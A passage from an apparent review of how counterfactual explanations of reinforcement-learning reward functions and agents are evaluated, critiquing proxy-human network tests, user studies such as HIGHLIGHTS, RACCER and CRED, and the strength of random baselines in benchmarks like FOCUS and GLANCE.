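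MCTO's lead over DaC is much smaller, at 0.06 on the contrastive task and 0.09 on the single task. Wehner and colleagues report it as significant ($p < 0.001$), but for each generator, all ten networks learned from one set of 800 CTEs. The test therefore shows that the lead is not an accident of the initial weights, but not that MCTO would win again if both generators produced a new batch. The same limitation applies to the comparison with Random, although a new batch seems much less likely to close a gap of 0.29 or 0.44.

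Even the best networks reached only about 0.60 on the combined set. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons: too few training examples, information lost in the features, situations that the CTEs did not cover, and noise in $R_\theta$. Poor coverage is the most likely reason, because the combined set contains exactly the same CTEs as the three own test sets, and networks trained on 800 examples with the same features scored around 0.95 on each of those sets. Noise and missing information would have lowered those scores too.

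### Quality values and informativeness

The three generators rank in the same order on informativeness as on quality value. Wehner and colleagues conclude from this that optimising for the quality value generally makes CTEs more informative. But two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six, and the generators differ in more than their quality values.

Their experiment with different criterion weights is more direct, because the generator stays the same. They drew 30 random sets of weights and used MCTO to produce 1,000 CTEs with each. For every set, they trained ten networks on 800 of its CTEs and tested them on the 6,000 CTEs left over from all 30 sets. They checked whether a higher weight on a criterion correlated with better predictions.

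The weight on Validity had the strongest correlation with informativeness on both tasks. Realisticness, Proximity, Diversity and State importance had moderate correlations, while Sparsity had almost none on the single task and a negative one on the contrastive task. With only 30 sets of weights, a rank correlation must be above about 0.36 to be significant at the 5% level, so the order of the middle criteria is uncertain. When Wehner and colleagues repeated the test with DaC, Validity again mattered a great deal, but State importance had a negative correlation on the contrastive task.

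A high weight on Validity favours pairs with very different rewards. Wehner and colleagues suspect that a network learns more from such pairs because they give it a wider range of values to predict. This suggests that choosing counterfactuals carefully can help, at least for a network, but the evidence is much stronger for some of the six criteria than for others.

We can probably infer little about people from the result for Sparsity, because they cannot compare as many features at once as a network can. The evidence is mixed even for networks, since the most informative of the 30 sets of weights for MCTO on the contrastive task had a Sparsity weight of 0.85. Wehner and colleagues say this may be a fluke.

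### The repeat with a linear model

To test whether the ranking depended on the learner, Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed number and add the results. They trained separate models for the two tasks, so neither task could benefit from what a model had learned for the other.

On the combined set, DaC came first on both tasks, MCTO second and Random last. The correlations were low, between 0.1 and 0.4. Wehner and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the models and the separate training.

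The features probably also contributed. The models had to predict an average reward per step, but many of the features are totals. Under the true reward function, one rescue in a single step gives an average of 10, while one rescue in ten steps gives an average of 1 if nothing else earns a reward. A linear model has to give the rescue the same value in both cases. It can add or subtract an amount that depends on the trajectory's length, but it cannot divide by that length. A neural network can learn to approximate the division.

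On the generators' own test sets, Random came first on both tasks, and the correlations for the three generators lay between 0.65 and 0.9. Only the thesis reports these scores for this repeat. Judged by them alone, random explanations would have seemed the best of the three, but Wehner thinks that random CTEs are probably just easier to predict.

The thesis and the paper agree on the ranking for the combined set but report different numbers. The range is 0.38 to 0.60 in Wehner's thesis and 0.1 to 0.4 in the later paper, and neither explains the change. If the thesis is right, linear models trained on random CTEs reached at least 0.38 on both tasks, while neural networks trained on random CTEs reached only 0.15 and 0.31. In that case, the random examples contained more usable information than the networks extracted, and part of Random's large deficit came from flexible networks learning patterns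 that hold only for random trajectories. The paper's numbers are too low to support this conclusion.

Random still ranks last on the combined set in both tasks when the learner is a linear model, but MCTO no longer ranks first. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this "calls into question" whether MCTO is the most effective generator, but they consider it weak evidence because the linear models predicted so poorly. That is a fair point if the aim is to get the most out of the CTEs, but it is less convincing if the aim is to find out what would help a person, since nobody has shown that people learn from CTEs more like a four-layer network than like a linear model. The result also weakens the case for a link between quality and informativeness, because MCTO's CTEs had higher average quality values than DaC's but the linear models learned less from them.

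### What the authors conclude and concede

Wehner and colleagues conclude that CTEs are informative for the proxy-human model and let it learn things about the reward function that hold for different kinds of trajectories, but do not lead to a complete understanding. They present MCTO as the most effective of the three generators. In the thesis, Wehner adds that MCTO is not necessarily the best choice for every learner and calls the comparison with the other two generators "unfair" because MCTO searches much more deeply.

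All the results come from one noisy reward function in one small environment. Another reward function might be easier or harder to explain. A larger environment would require many more CTEs to cover the situations that can occur. The features are also specific to the burning building, so anyone applying the test elsewhere would have to design new ones by hand.

Another limitation is the reliance on the policy $\pi_\theta$, which produces all the original trajectories and helps MCTO and DaC build counterfactuals. Wehner points out that this keeps the explanations close to what the policy already does. It also means that someone has to train a policy on the reward function before explaining that function, although in a dangerous setting one would want to inspect the reward function first. Wehner would have preferred a test set that covered most of the situations the reward function could face,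 which the combined set does not.

The most important limitation is that no people took part in the experiments. A person could not study 800 examples, and Wehner can only hope that people would need far fewer than a network. He reports that he and a few informal test subjects found CTEs helpful. They noticed that $R_\theta$ sometimes did not reward using the extinguisher, and that it often gave higher rewards when the player stood on a person's cell, even when this had no apparent benefit. Both are errors that new demonstrations could correct. But this was not a controlled test, and he does not say whether they would have noticed the same errors in randomly generated CTEs.

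## Studies in which people saw random or selected examples

Several research groups have compared selected examples with random or simpler ones by showing them to people instead of networks. None of the experiments below used CTEs. One used random starting states, another random actions and a third random video clips, so beating "random" examples does not always mean the same thing.

### Videos of an agent in unfamiliar rooms

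In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested whether videos of an agent help people predict how it will act from a starting point it did not have in training. The agent moves towards a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each watched ten videos and then answered ten questions.

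One group watched trajectories drawn at random from the agent's recorded runs, which all began in the same room. A second group watched trajectories containing the ten "critical" states, where the policy had the lowest entropy, an idea shared with State importance. For the third group, a separate exploration policy first steered the agent to a state drawn uniformly from all reachable states, and the video showed what the agent did from there. Frost and colleagues call these states counterfactual because the agent would not normally have visited them.

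The agent's own policy chose the actions in all the videos, whereas the Random generator of Wehner and colleagues picks actions at random. The experiment compares two random samples of videos, with the counterfactual videos drawn from a much wider range of starting points. Neither sample involves a search for informative examples.

| Videos | Task 1: correct | Participants | Task 2: correct | Participants |
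|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |
| Guessing | 33% | | 50% | |

In the first task, participants saw the agent in a new room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. Frost and colleagues made the two wrong videos with hand-written policies. One policy always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the other two groups ($p < 0.05$, one-sided t-test), but scored barely above guessing.

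The other groups scored far below guessing, which suggests that the videos misled them. The agent usually reached the goal when it started in its training room and usually failed when it started in the test room. People who had only seen it start in the training room presumably picked the video in which it succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The counterfactual videos corrected this impression by including the test room, but people did not learn to recognise the agent's behaviour from them.

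In the second task, participants predicted whether each of two agents would succeed from each of the four rooms. One agent could succeed only from the top-left room and the other only from the bottom-right room. The random and critical videos showed both agents starting in the top-left room. A viewer who expects each agent to do the same in every room as it did in the videos will be right about one room in four for the first agent and three in four for the second. This mistake therefore lowers accuracy much less than it did in the first task, which may explain why the counterfactual videos had no significant advantage.

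The second task was also a poor test of understanding. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, anyone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups. The groups were also small. With ten yes-or-no answers per person, the difference between the counterfactual and random groups has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, and the observed difference was 6 points.

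Some answers from the first task are probably missing, which makes its results less certain. Ten people answering ten questions each should produce whole percentages, but Frost and colleagues report 14.58% and 36.38%. They also describe the test room as the bottom-right room in one sentence and the top-right room in the next.

### Counterfactuals from two different generators

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, compared counterfactuals from a search with counterfactuals from another generator. Their agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid and can chop down trees and walls that block its way. RACCER searches through sequences of actions that start in the current state. It looks for a state in which the agent would choose a different action, such as shooting instead of moving, and minimises

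$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

$R$ is the number of actions needed to reach the counterfactual state, and $F$ is one minus the probability that the agent would take them. $S$ is the share of simulated attempts that end without the agent choosing the desired action. The baseline, GANterfactual-RL, is a neural network that translates the current state into one in which the agent should choose the desired action. Because this baseline doesn't choose examples at random, the study can show which generator is better but not whether either beats chance.

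Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online, and 121 passed the attention checks, 58 in the baseline group and 63 in the RACCER group. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states, each with the agent's action and two counterfactuals. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the baseline group 70.94% ($p = 0.0185$, one-tailed Mann–Whitney test).

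Participants also had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the baseline group 58.62%, when guessing would give 50%. RACCER helped people predict single actions but showed no sign of helping them recognise each agent's goal.

The 5-point gain in prediction may have arisen because some of the baseline group's examples were false. When Gajcin and Dusparic checked the two generators automatically, the agent chose the stated action in all of RACCER's counterfactuals but in only 58% of the baseline's. They removed unrealistic states from the user study but do not mention removing counterfactuals with the wrong action. A third group that saw randomly chosen states with correct actions would have shown whether minimising $L$ helped or whether true examples were enough.

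An earlier experiment also gives little reason to think that an elaborate generator is necessary. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants trying to identify a flawed agent did significantly better with counterfactual states from a neural network ($p = 0.0011$), and also with simpler nearest-neighbour counterfactuals ($p = 0.0009$). Similar p-values do not prove that the two kinds were equally helpful. The nearest-neighbour method is also a simple baseline rather than a random one, because it selects examples for closeness.

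### Choosing among finished examples

Two older experiments isolate selection much better because the random and selected examples came from the same source. The first tested HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm from 2018 that summarises an agent's behaviour in a few video clips. It picks moments in which the choice of action matters most, which it measures by

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In Pac-Man, $I(s)$ tends to be large when a ghost is close, since one move leads to safety and another to being eaten.

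The HIGHLIGHTS study used three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Each summary had five clips of 40 states each. The random summaries used clips drawn uniformly from the agent's play, and a third kind, called First, used the first five clips. Every clip showed the agent following its own policy, so the summaries differed only in which clips they included.

In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for picking the better one. Everyone saw all three kinds of summary. The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, 78% would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The reported p-value is 0.001, but the test statistic ($\chi^2 = 6.93$) corresponds to about 0.008, which is still significant.

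HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds by a factor of 12.09 compared with First. First was particularly misleading when the best agent was paired with the worst, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game and participants mistook this for bad play. With First as the only baseline, HIGHLIGHTS would have looked far more effective than it does compared with random clips.

In the first experiment, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the comparison between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In the developers' second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 3.06 over random clips, and the advantage was significant for every pair of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that avoids showing similar clips, raised the odds by a factor of 5.15. Different participants could see different random clips, so a single poor draw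 probably doesn't explain the advantage.

Other researchers later repeated the comparison with Pac-Man agents. They prepared ten random summaries and assigned them to participants at random, again to avoid relying on a single draw. People who saw important states understood the agents significantly better than people who saw typical ones. Adding saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen the agent attends to, had mixed effects.

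The content of an example may matter as well as the choice of example. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes two user studies in which participants saw states selected by HIGHLIGHTS or drawn uniformly from the agent's runs, with or without reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected reward into its sources. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), adding the decomposition improved people's performance compared with summaries alone, whether the states were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or by frequency. By analogy, a CTE might be more useful if it showed which parts of the behaviour earned the reward instead of only the average.

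*From Actions to Words* (2025) used HIGHLIGHTS itself as a baseline, comparing it with SySLLM, which uses a language model to write a summary of the agent's behaviour. All four groups of participants received summaries from one or both methods, and none received random clips. The experiment can therefore test whether text works better than selected video, but it cannot replicate the 2018 result.

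The second experiment, on text, involved Polyjuice, a language model that makes small changes to a sentence, such as replacing a word or adding a negation. Its developers used it in 2021 to examine a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In one case, the classifier was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. When Polyjuice replaced "friend" with "woman" in one of them, the prediction changed.

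This change was surprising because SHAP, a method that gives each word a weight for its influence on the output, had given "friend" a low weight. The developers' selection rule picks rewritten sentences like this one, for which the classifier's output changes much more, or much less, than expected from the SHAP weights.

Thirteen graduate students with experience in explaining models took part. In each round they saw a pair of questions, the classifier's answer and the SHAP weights, and then tried up to ten changes of their own. Afterwards they predicted the classifier's answer for six new changes. Two were random Polyjuice sentences, two were Polyjuice sentences chosen for surprise, and two came from experts who had tried to write surprising examples. Because Polyjuice generated both the random and the surprising sentences, comparing them isolates the effect of selecting among finished counterfactuals.

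The developers counted errors as a success, reasoning that an example tells people something new if they would have predicted it wrongly. Participants made the most errors on the sentences chosen for surprise. They got 45% (±6%) of these wrong, only slightly better than guessing. These sentences were at least as close to the originals as the others were, so larger edits did not cause the errors.

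However, participants only predicted the classifier's answers and were not tested on further examples afterwards, so the error rate measures only how much the selected sentences could have taught them. The selection rule also partly produces the result, because it picks cases where the SHAP weights are misleading, and participants had just studied those weights. Seeing a collection of exceptions might even make people worse at predicting ordinary cases. The developers could have checked this by showing one group random sentences and another group surprising ones, both with the classifier's answers, and then testing both groups on the same new questions.

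There are few newer experiments of this kind for learning agents. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning. In a 2026 study, people see random trajectories, but they answer questions about them instead of learning from them.

### Random trajectories as questions

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let a robot learn a reward function from a person's answers. The robot shows two trajectories and asks which one the person prefers. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a route and the distance travelled on grass, and after each answer it updates its beliefs about the weights $w$. The best question is the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most:

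$$f(\xi_A, \xi_B) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I[H(w \mid I)]$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two trajectories, $I$ is the answer, and $H$ is the entropy of the robot's beliefs. CRED samples several sets of weights that the person might have, finds a good trajectory for each, and asks about the pair with the highest $f$. It also searches for changes to the environment, such as turning a paved road into gravel, that make this pair more informative.

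The random baseline generates trajectories by random behaviour in randomly altered environments, but still uses $f$ to choose which pair to ask about. This is the reverse of the Polyjuice experiment, where the choice among candidates was random but the candidates were not. A second baseline generates trajectories from the robot's current average estimate of the weights, with some random exploration.

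Tung and colleagues asked 25 people six questions per task. They told the participants what to prefer so that they could compare the learned reward function with the true one. In the tabletop task, the robot arm was supposed to avoid passing over electronics, and in the navigation task, a delivery robot was supposed to avoid asphalt roads.

| Median (interquartile range) | CRED | Random trajectories | Average estimate |
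|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, tabletop | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Correlation with true reward, navigation | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |

CRED's lead over the random baseline was significant in the navigation task but not in the tabletop task, even though the medians were slightly further apart there. Tung and colleagues report a few outliers in the tabletop task and suspect some participants did not follow the instructions.

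A good question and a good explanation should both separate reward functions that would otherwise look alike. In the example of the swerving car, a swerve to the opposite side would be useful for either purpose. But in CRED the robot does the inference with an explicit formula, and the person only has to compare two trajectories. The result shows that carefully generated pairs can elicit more information from people than random ones. It is weaker evidence that such pairs would teach people more.

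### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

CRED uses correlations to measure what the robot learned and ratings of workload and ease to measure how the participants felt about the questions. Experiments with explanations also need to separate measured understanding from ratings, as the highway experiment with ACTER showed.

In the second HIGHLIGHTS experiment, ratings alone would have understated how much the selection helped. People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. When asked which summary was more helpful, they gave a median answer of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and 7 favoured HIGHLIGHTS. The preference was significant only for the best-trained agent.

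In the RACCER study, ratings alone would have made RACCER's explanations seem more helpful than they were. Participants found them significantly more useful, detailed and complete than the baseline's, but were no better at choosing the agent that suited a given goal. They did not find RACCER's explanations significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

Trust ratings are an especially poor measure of understanding when the model may be faulty. Someone who learns from an explanation that a reward function ignores the fire extinguisher should trust the function less. A random explanation that missed the fault could leave trust unchanged and so score higher.

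*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has separate hypotheses about whether participants recognise the causes of an agent's failures and about their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. Its 70 participants received either the explanations or no explanation, and there was no random baseline. For *iFlip* (2026), a method that generates counterfactual news sentences, participants rated completeness, understandability and cohesiveness on a scale. These ratings don't measure whether the sentences helped anyone predict the classifier's output.

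People's preferences also differ from the criteria that generators optimise. In a pilot study with 20 crowd-workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the counterfactual chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. A model of how people choose, developed from a second study with 41 participants, predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. A generator could use this model to produce explanations that people like, but researchers would still have to test whether people learn more from them.

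### Why a network cannot replace people

A proxy-human model is faster and cheaper to use than experiments with people, but it can give misleading results on criteria meant to reduce human effort. Sparsity is the clearest example. The network of Wehner and colleagues receives 92 numbers for a pair of trajectories, whether each has three steps or thirty, so the longer pair is no harder for it to process.

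A person would have to follow 60 steps instead of 6, remember where the player was and who still needed rescuing, and work out which of the many differences explained the gap in reward. People can compare only a few features at once, so they may learn more from a short pair even if it contains less information. The network can lose information when trajectories get shorter, but it cannot benefit from the reduced effort. Sparsity's lack of effect on the network would therefore be expected even if Sparsity were the most important criterion for people.

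Limiting the network to a few features would remove part of this problem, but researchers would still have to guess how people generalise. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) considers that people might copy what the agent did in similar states, or might infer its goal and work out which actions it would take to get there. Participants saw a summary selected for one of these two kinds of learner and predicted the agent's actions in states that the summary left out. The summaries were short enough for a person to study. One gridworld summary contained six trajectories of four actions each, whereas each proxy-human network was trained on 800 CTEs.

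The choice between such models matters because a summary that suits one learner may not suit another. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, each simulated learner reconstructed the agent's policy most accurately from summaries selected for that kind of learner. Some summaries for Pac-Man and an HIV treatment simulator still worked reasonably well with a different learner, but none did in the gridworld. The ranking of MCTO and DaC changed when a linear model replaced the neural network, which may be a similar effect.

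CRED directly compares simulated and real people. In navigation, random trajectories in randomised environments were competitive with CRED when simulated users answered the questions. These trajectories did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider variety of features, and a simulated user can calculate the reward of an aimless route as easily as that of a sensible one. Real participants found the random trajectories harder to compare, and the robot learned less from their answers. The number of questions may explain part of the difference, since real participants answered only six, while CRED needed around 16 to learn the navigation preferences in simulation.

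## Random baselines in automatic benchmarks

Many comparisons of counterfactual methods measure only properties of the counterfactuals themselves, without presenting them to a human or simulated recipient. Some of these benchmarks include a method called "random", but the procedures given that name vary widely in strength. Adding noise to every feature at once gives a baseline that almost any search will beat, while randomly changing a few features that affect the model's output can give better results than some non-random methods.

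### Removing features at random

*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) compares three search methods with a random one on 13 datasets. In a typical case, a model predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. Each film is a feature, which is zero unless the person has watched it, so nearly all of a person's features are zero. The paper's counterfactual explanations are sets of active (nonzero) features whose removal changes the prediction, and smaller sets are better. For example, the model would no longer classify Sam as male if he had not watched *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible*.

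SEDC, the oldest of the search methods, tries removing each active feature, keeps the removal that lowers the model's score most, and then looks for the best feature to remove along with it. LIME-C and SHAP-C estimate each feature's contribution from 5,000 randomly altered copies of the input, then remove features in order of importance until the prediction changes. The random method removes one randomly chosen feature at a time and puts it back if the score doesn't fall.

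The table gives the median explanation size for eight of the datasets with linear models. The three search methods had the same medians.

| Dataset | Average number of active features | Search methods | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ecommerce | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Airline | 7.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Fraud | 11.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20news | 68.0 | 2 | 11 |
| Facebook | 83.0 | 3 | 8 |
| Movielens_1m | 168.5 | 3 | 9 |
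| Libimseti | 229.2 | 3 | 29 |

The search methods found significantly smaller explanations than the random method on ten of the 13 datasets. On the other three, Flickr, Ecommerce and Fraud, the random method performed as well as the search methods, which Ramon and colleagues attribute to the small number of active features in these datasets.

Suppose an input has $m$ active features, and removing any one of $k$ of them changes the prediction. Put the features in random order. The $k$ decisive features divide the other $m-k$ into $k+1$ groups: those before the first decisive feature, those between one decisive feature and the next, and those after the last. By symmetry, the groups have the same average size, so $(m-k)/(k+1)$ features come before the first decisive one. The average number of removals needed is therefore

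$$\frac{m-k}{k+1} + 1 = \frac{m+1}{k+1}$$

If removing exactly one of the active features would change the prediction, a perfect search needs one removal. Random removal needs 1.5 on average if there are two active features, and 50.5 if there are 100. If removing any one of ten features among the 100 would change the prediction, the average falls to 9.2.

This formula describes blind removal, whereas the random method of Ramon and colleagues checks the score after every step and leaves out only features that support the prediction. If $h$ features support the prediction and their effects don't depend on one another, the average explanation size is $(h+1)/(k+1)$. With 100 active features, 20 of which support the prediction, and one decisive feature, the method returns 10.5 features on average, compared with 50.5 for blind removal. If the decisive feature were the only one that supported the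 prediction, the method would always return the perfect explanation, but would still need 50.5 tries on average to find it.

On Libimseti, the smallest explanation typically contains three features. If only one set of three could change the prediction, blind removal would have to continue until all three were gone. In a random order of $m$ features, the last of $r$ particular ones comes at position $r(m+1)/(r+1)$ on average, which is about 172 for three out of 229. The random method's median was 29, so checking the score must have helped a great deal, or many other sets must also change the prediction, or both.

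The result for Fraud needs a different explanation, since its inputs have about as many active features as those in some datasets where random did worse. SHAP-C failed on Fraud inputs with more than 12 active features, which made up 18% of the inputs for the linear model and 25% for the non-linear one. Ramon and colleagues compared the sizes only for inputs that every method could explain, which excluded these larger inputs, where a search should help most. SHAP-C could also explain them with 7,000 altered copies instead of 5,000, but the comparison with random used 5,000. The Flickr result for non-linear models has a similar weakness, because each search method explained fewer than 30% of the inputs.

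A search can also become partly random. With some non-linear models, removing any single feature leaves the score unchanged, so SEDC picks one at random and continues. It may then reach its limit of 50 steps without finding an explanation. On the Facebook dataset, SEDC explained 70% of the inputs for the non-linear model and LIME-C explained 93%.

### Noise on every feature

*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) used a much weaker random baseline. FOCUS explains tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree's output changes abruptly when a feature crosses a threshold and is constant everywhere else, so an algorithm that looks for a direction in which the output improves, such as the one by Wachter and colleagues, cannot find one. FOCUS replaces each threshold with a smooth curve, uses the smoothed model to decide how to adjust the input, and checks whether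 the original model's prediction has changed.

The baseline adds Gaussian noise to all the features, which range from 0 to 1. It makes 1,000 attempts and keeps the counterfactual closest to the original. Even with this selection, FOCUS found closer counterfactuals on average in all 36 combinations of dataset, type of model and distance measure. Compared with Feature Tweaking, which changes an input just enough to reach a different leaf of a tree, FOCUS found significantly closer counterfactuals in 20 combinations and significantly more distant ones in eight, with no significant difference in the other eight.

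The noise baseline had little chance of doing well. On HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, FOCUS's counterfactuals for a decision tree were an average Euclidean distance of 0.133 from the originals, compared with 1.638 for the baseline. If the stated noise level of 0.5 is a standard deviation, noise on 23 features typically moves an input by about $0.5\sqrt{23} \approx 2.4$, and the chance that a single attempt lands within 0.133 of the original is less than one in $10^{24}$. Even a trillion attempts would be very unlikely to produce one that close.

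Changing one randomly chosen feature would have made a stronger baseline. Every feature lies between 0 and 1, so changing one moves the input by at most 1. On HELOC, any single-feature change that altered the prediction would therefore have stayed closer to the original input than the noise baseline did on average.

The results for Wine Quality suggest that such changes often exist. Lucic and Haned found that Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals for a decision tree had an average distance of 0.269 by both the Euclidean and Manhattan formulas. The Manhattan distance adds up the changes in all features, which equals the Euclidean distance only if a single feature changes. Changing one feature must therefore have been enough for practically every wine. The noise baseline changed all 11 features and had an average Euclidean distance of 1.191.

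Lucic and Haned also tuned four settings of FOCUS to minimise the average distance, but they report only one noise level for the baseline. Less noise would have produced closer counterfactuals, though fewer attempts would have changed the prediction. Wehner and colleagues, by contrast, tuned their random baseline too.

### Informed random changes

DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals for the same input, offers a random algorithm that works more like the single-feature baseline. It randomly picks features to change and tests whether the result reaches the target class. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) used this algorithm inside a larger method.

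GLANCE looks for a small set of changes that would help a whole population, such as four pieces of advice for everyone whose loan application a model rejects. One version, C-GLANCE, groups similar people and generates candidate changes for the average member of each group. It merges groups whose members are similar or need similar changes until four are left. For each remaining group, it then picks the candidate change that reverses the decision for the most members.

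Kavouras and colleagues judged methods by the share of people they help and the average cost of the changes they propose for those people. Using candidates from DiCE's random algorithm, C-GLANCE was at least as good as a competitor on both measures, and better on one, in 39 of 72 comparisons, while the reverse happened once. One competitor, CET, which relies on mathematical optimisation, had not finished after 20 hours on a dataset of about 30,000 people. Random candidates can evidently be good enough if the method that chooses among them is good.

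They then tested other ways of generating candidates while leaving the rest of GLANCE unchanged. Their own generator, Random Sampling, changes only the three features that most influence the model's decisions. For categorical features such as occupation, it considers only the ten categories most common among people with a favourable decision. A nearest-neighbour generator makes no random changes because it takes its candidates from similar people who received a favourable decision.

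Random Sampling had the lowest cost in 41 of 60 combinations of dataset, model, GLANCE version and number of changes, and DiCE's random algorithm had the lowest in 15. For a neural network trained on census data, C-GLANCE's average cost was 2.03 with Random Sampling, 4.6 with DiCE and 6.04 with nearest neighbours. Beating a benchmark's "random" method would be a real achievement if that method were Random Sampling, but not if it were the noise baseline from the FOCUS experiment.

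The count of 41 makes Random Sampling look somewhat better than it was, because the average cost leaves out people for whom none of the changes work. The difference in coverage was especially large for one model on HELOC:

| Candidates for C-GLANCE | People helped | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random Sampling | 82.75% | 9.6 |
| DiCE's random algorithm | 98.94% | 19.99 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.51% | 19.3 |

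Kavouras and colleagues point out that low costs are easier to achieve for a smaller group, especially one close to the model's decision boundary. But this may not explain the whole difference. To raise Random Sampling's average to DiCE's, the additional 16% of people would need an average cost of about 73. On the census data with logistic regression, both generators helped everybody, and C-GLANCE still had a lower cost with Random Sampling (0.72) than with DiCE (1.04).

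Because Random Sampling limits both the features and the categories, the comparison doesn't show which restriction lowered its cost. The restriction to common categories can't have contributed on HELOC, which has no categorical features.

### The best possible counterfactual

A random baseline shows how well one can do with little or no searching, but not how much better one could do. Suppose a random method finds counterfactuals at an average distance of 10 and a new method reduces this to 4. That would be close to perfect if the smallest possible distance were 3.9, but leave a lot of room for improvement if it were 1. With the average distances $d_{random}$, $d_{method}$ and $d_{best}$, one can calculate the share of the possible gain that a method achieves:

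$$\frac{d_{random} - d_{method}}{d_{random} - d_{best}}$$

In the example, the share is 98% if the smallest possible distance is 3.9 and 67% if it is 1.

Finding the smallest distance can take too long. Ramon and colleagues tried every combination of films for a person who had watched 34 films. The smallest explanation contained six films, so the search had to consider up to 1.7 million combinations and took almost two hours. For someone who had watched 151, the program ran out of memory.

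The structure of tree ensembles makes it much easier to find the exact closest counterfactual. Each tree divides the input space at fixed thresholds, so together the trees cut it into boxes, and the prediction is constant within each box. The closest counterfactual is therefore the nearest point of the nearest box with the desired prediction. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, build an index of the boxes once and use it for every query to rule out large groups of boxes that can't contain anything closer than the best counterfactual found so far.

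They tested the method on random forests with 100 trees and compared it with several heuristics, including LIRE, which searches only boxes that contain training data. The table shows how far each heuristic's counterfactuals lay from the original input, as a multiple of the smallest possible distance, and how often the heuristic failed to find a counterfactual.

| Dataset | DiCE: distance | DiCE: failures | LIRE: distance | LIRE: failures | Feature Tweaking: distance | Feature Tweaking: failures |
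|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.8 | 2.2% | 2.3 | 0% | 1.6 | 93.2% |
| Reoffending | 1.0 | 15.1% | 1.1 | 0% | 1.0 | 41.4% |
| Credit | 1.3 | 16.6% | 1.3 | 0% | 1.0 | 63.0% |
| Diabetes | 4.4 | 1.0% | 2.4 | 0% | 3.2 | 79.3% |
| Seeds | 4.8 | 1.0% | 3.4 | 0% | 1.9 | 78.5% |

As in GLANCE, the distances cover only successful cases. Feature Tweaking's ratio of 1.6 on the breast cancer data looks better than LIRE's 2.3, but it covers only 7% of the queries, and those may well be the easiest ones.

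In one example from the breast cancer data, raising one measurement by one point was enough to change the prediction from benign to malignant. DiCE raised one measurement by three points and another by one. A comparison with random noise might have made DiCE's result look excellent, since noise would probably have changed all nine measurements.

Khouna and colleagues describe DiCE as "sampling-based" but do not name the algorithm they ran, so its results can't serve as a random baseline. The FOCUS experiment also included the HELOC credit data, but its forest had 500 trees and its features were prepared differently, so a baseline from that experiment can't be used either.

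The film and text experiments provide both a random baseline and an optimum when the model is linear, because SEDC provably finds the smallest explanation in that case. On Libimseti, the median explanation size was 3 for SEDC and 29 for random. LIME-C and SHAP-C also had a median of 3, so they matched the optimum by that measure, although neither is guaranteed to do so. On Flickr, the medians for SEDC and random were both 1, so no search could have beaten random at the median.

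Finding an exact solution is not always slow. On the diabetes data, Khouna and colleagues' method took about 500 seconds to build the index and answer 1,000 queries, while DiCE took 1,278 seconds and found worse answers. An older exact method, which solves a new optimisation problem for every query, took almost 12 hours.

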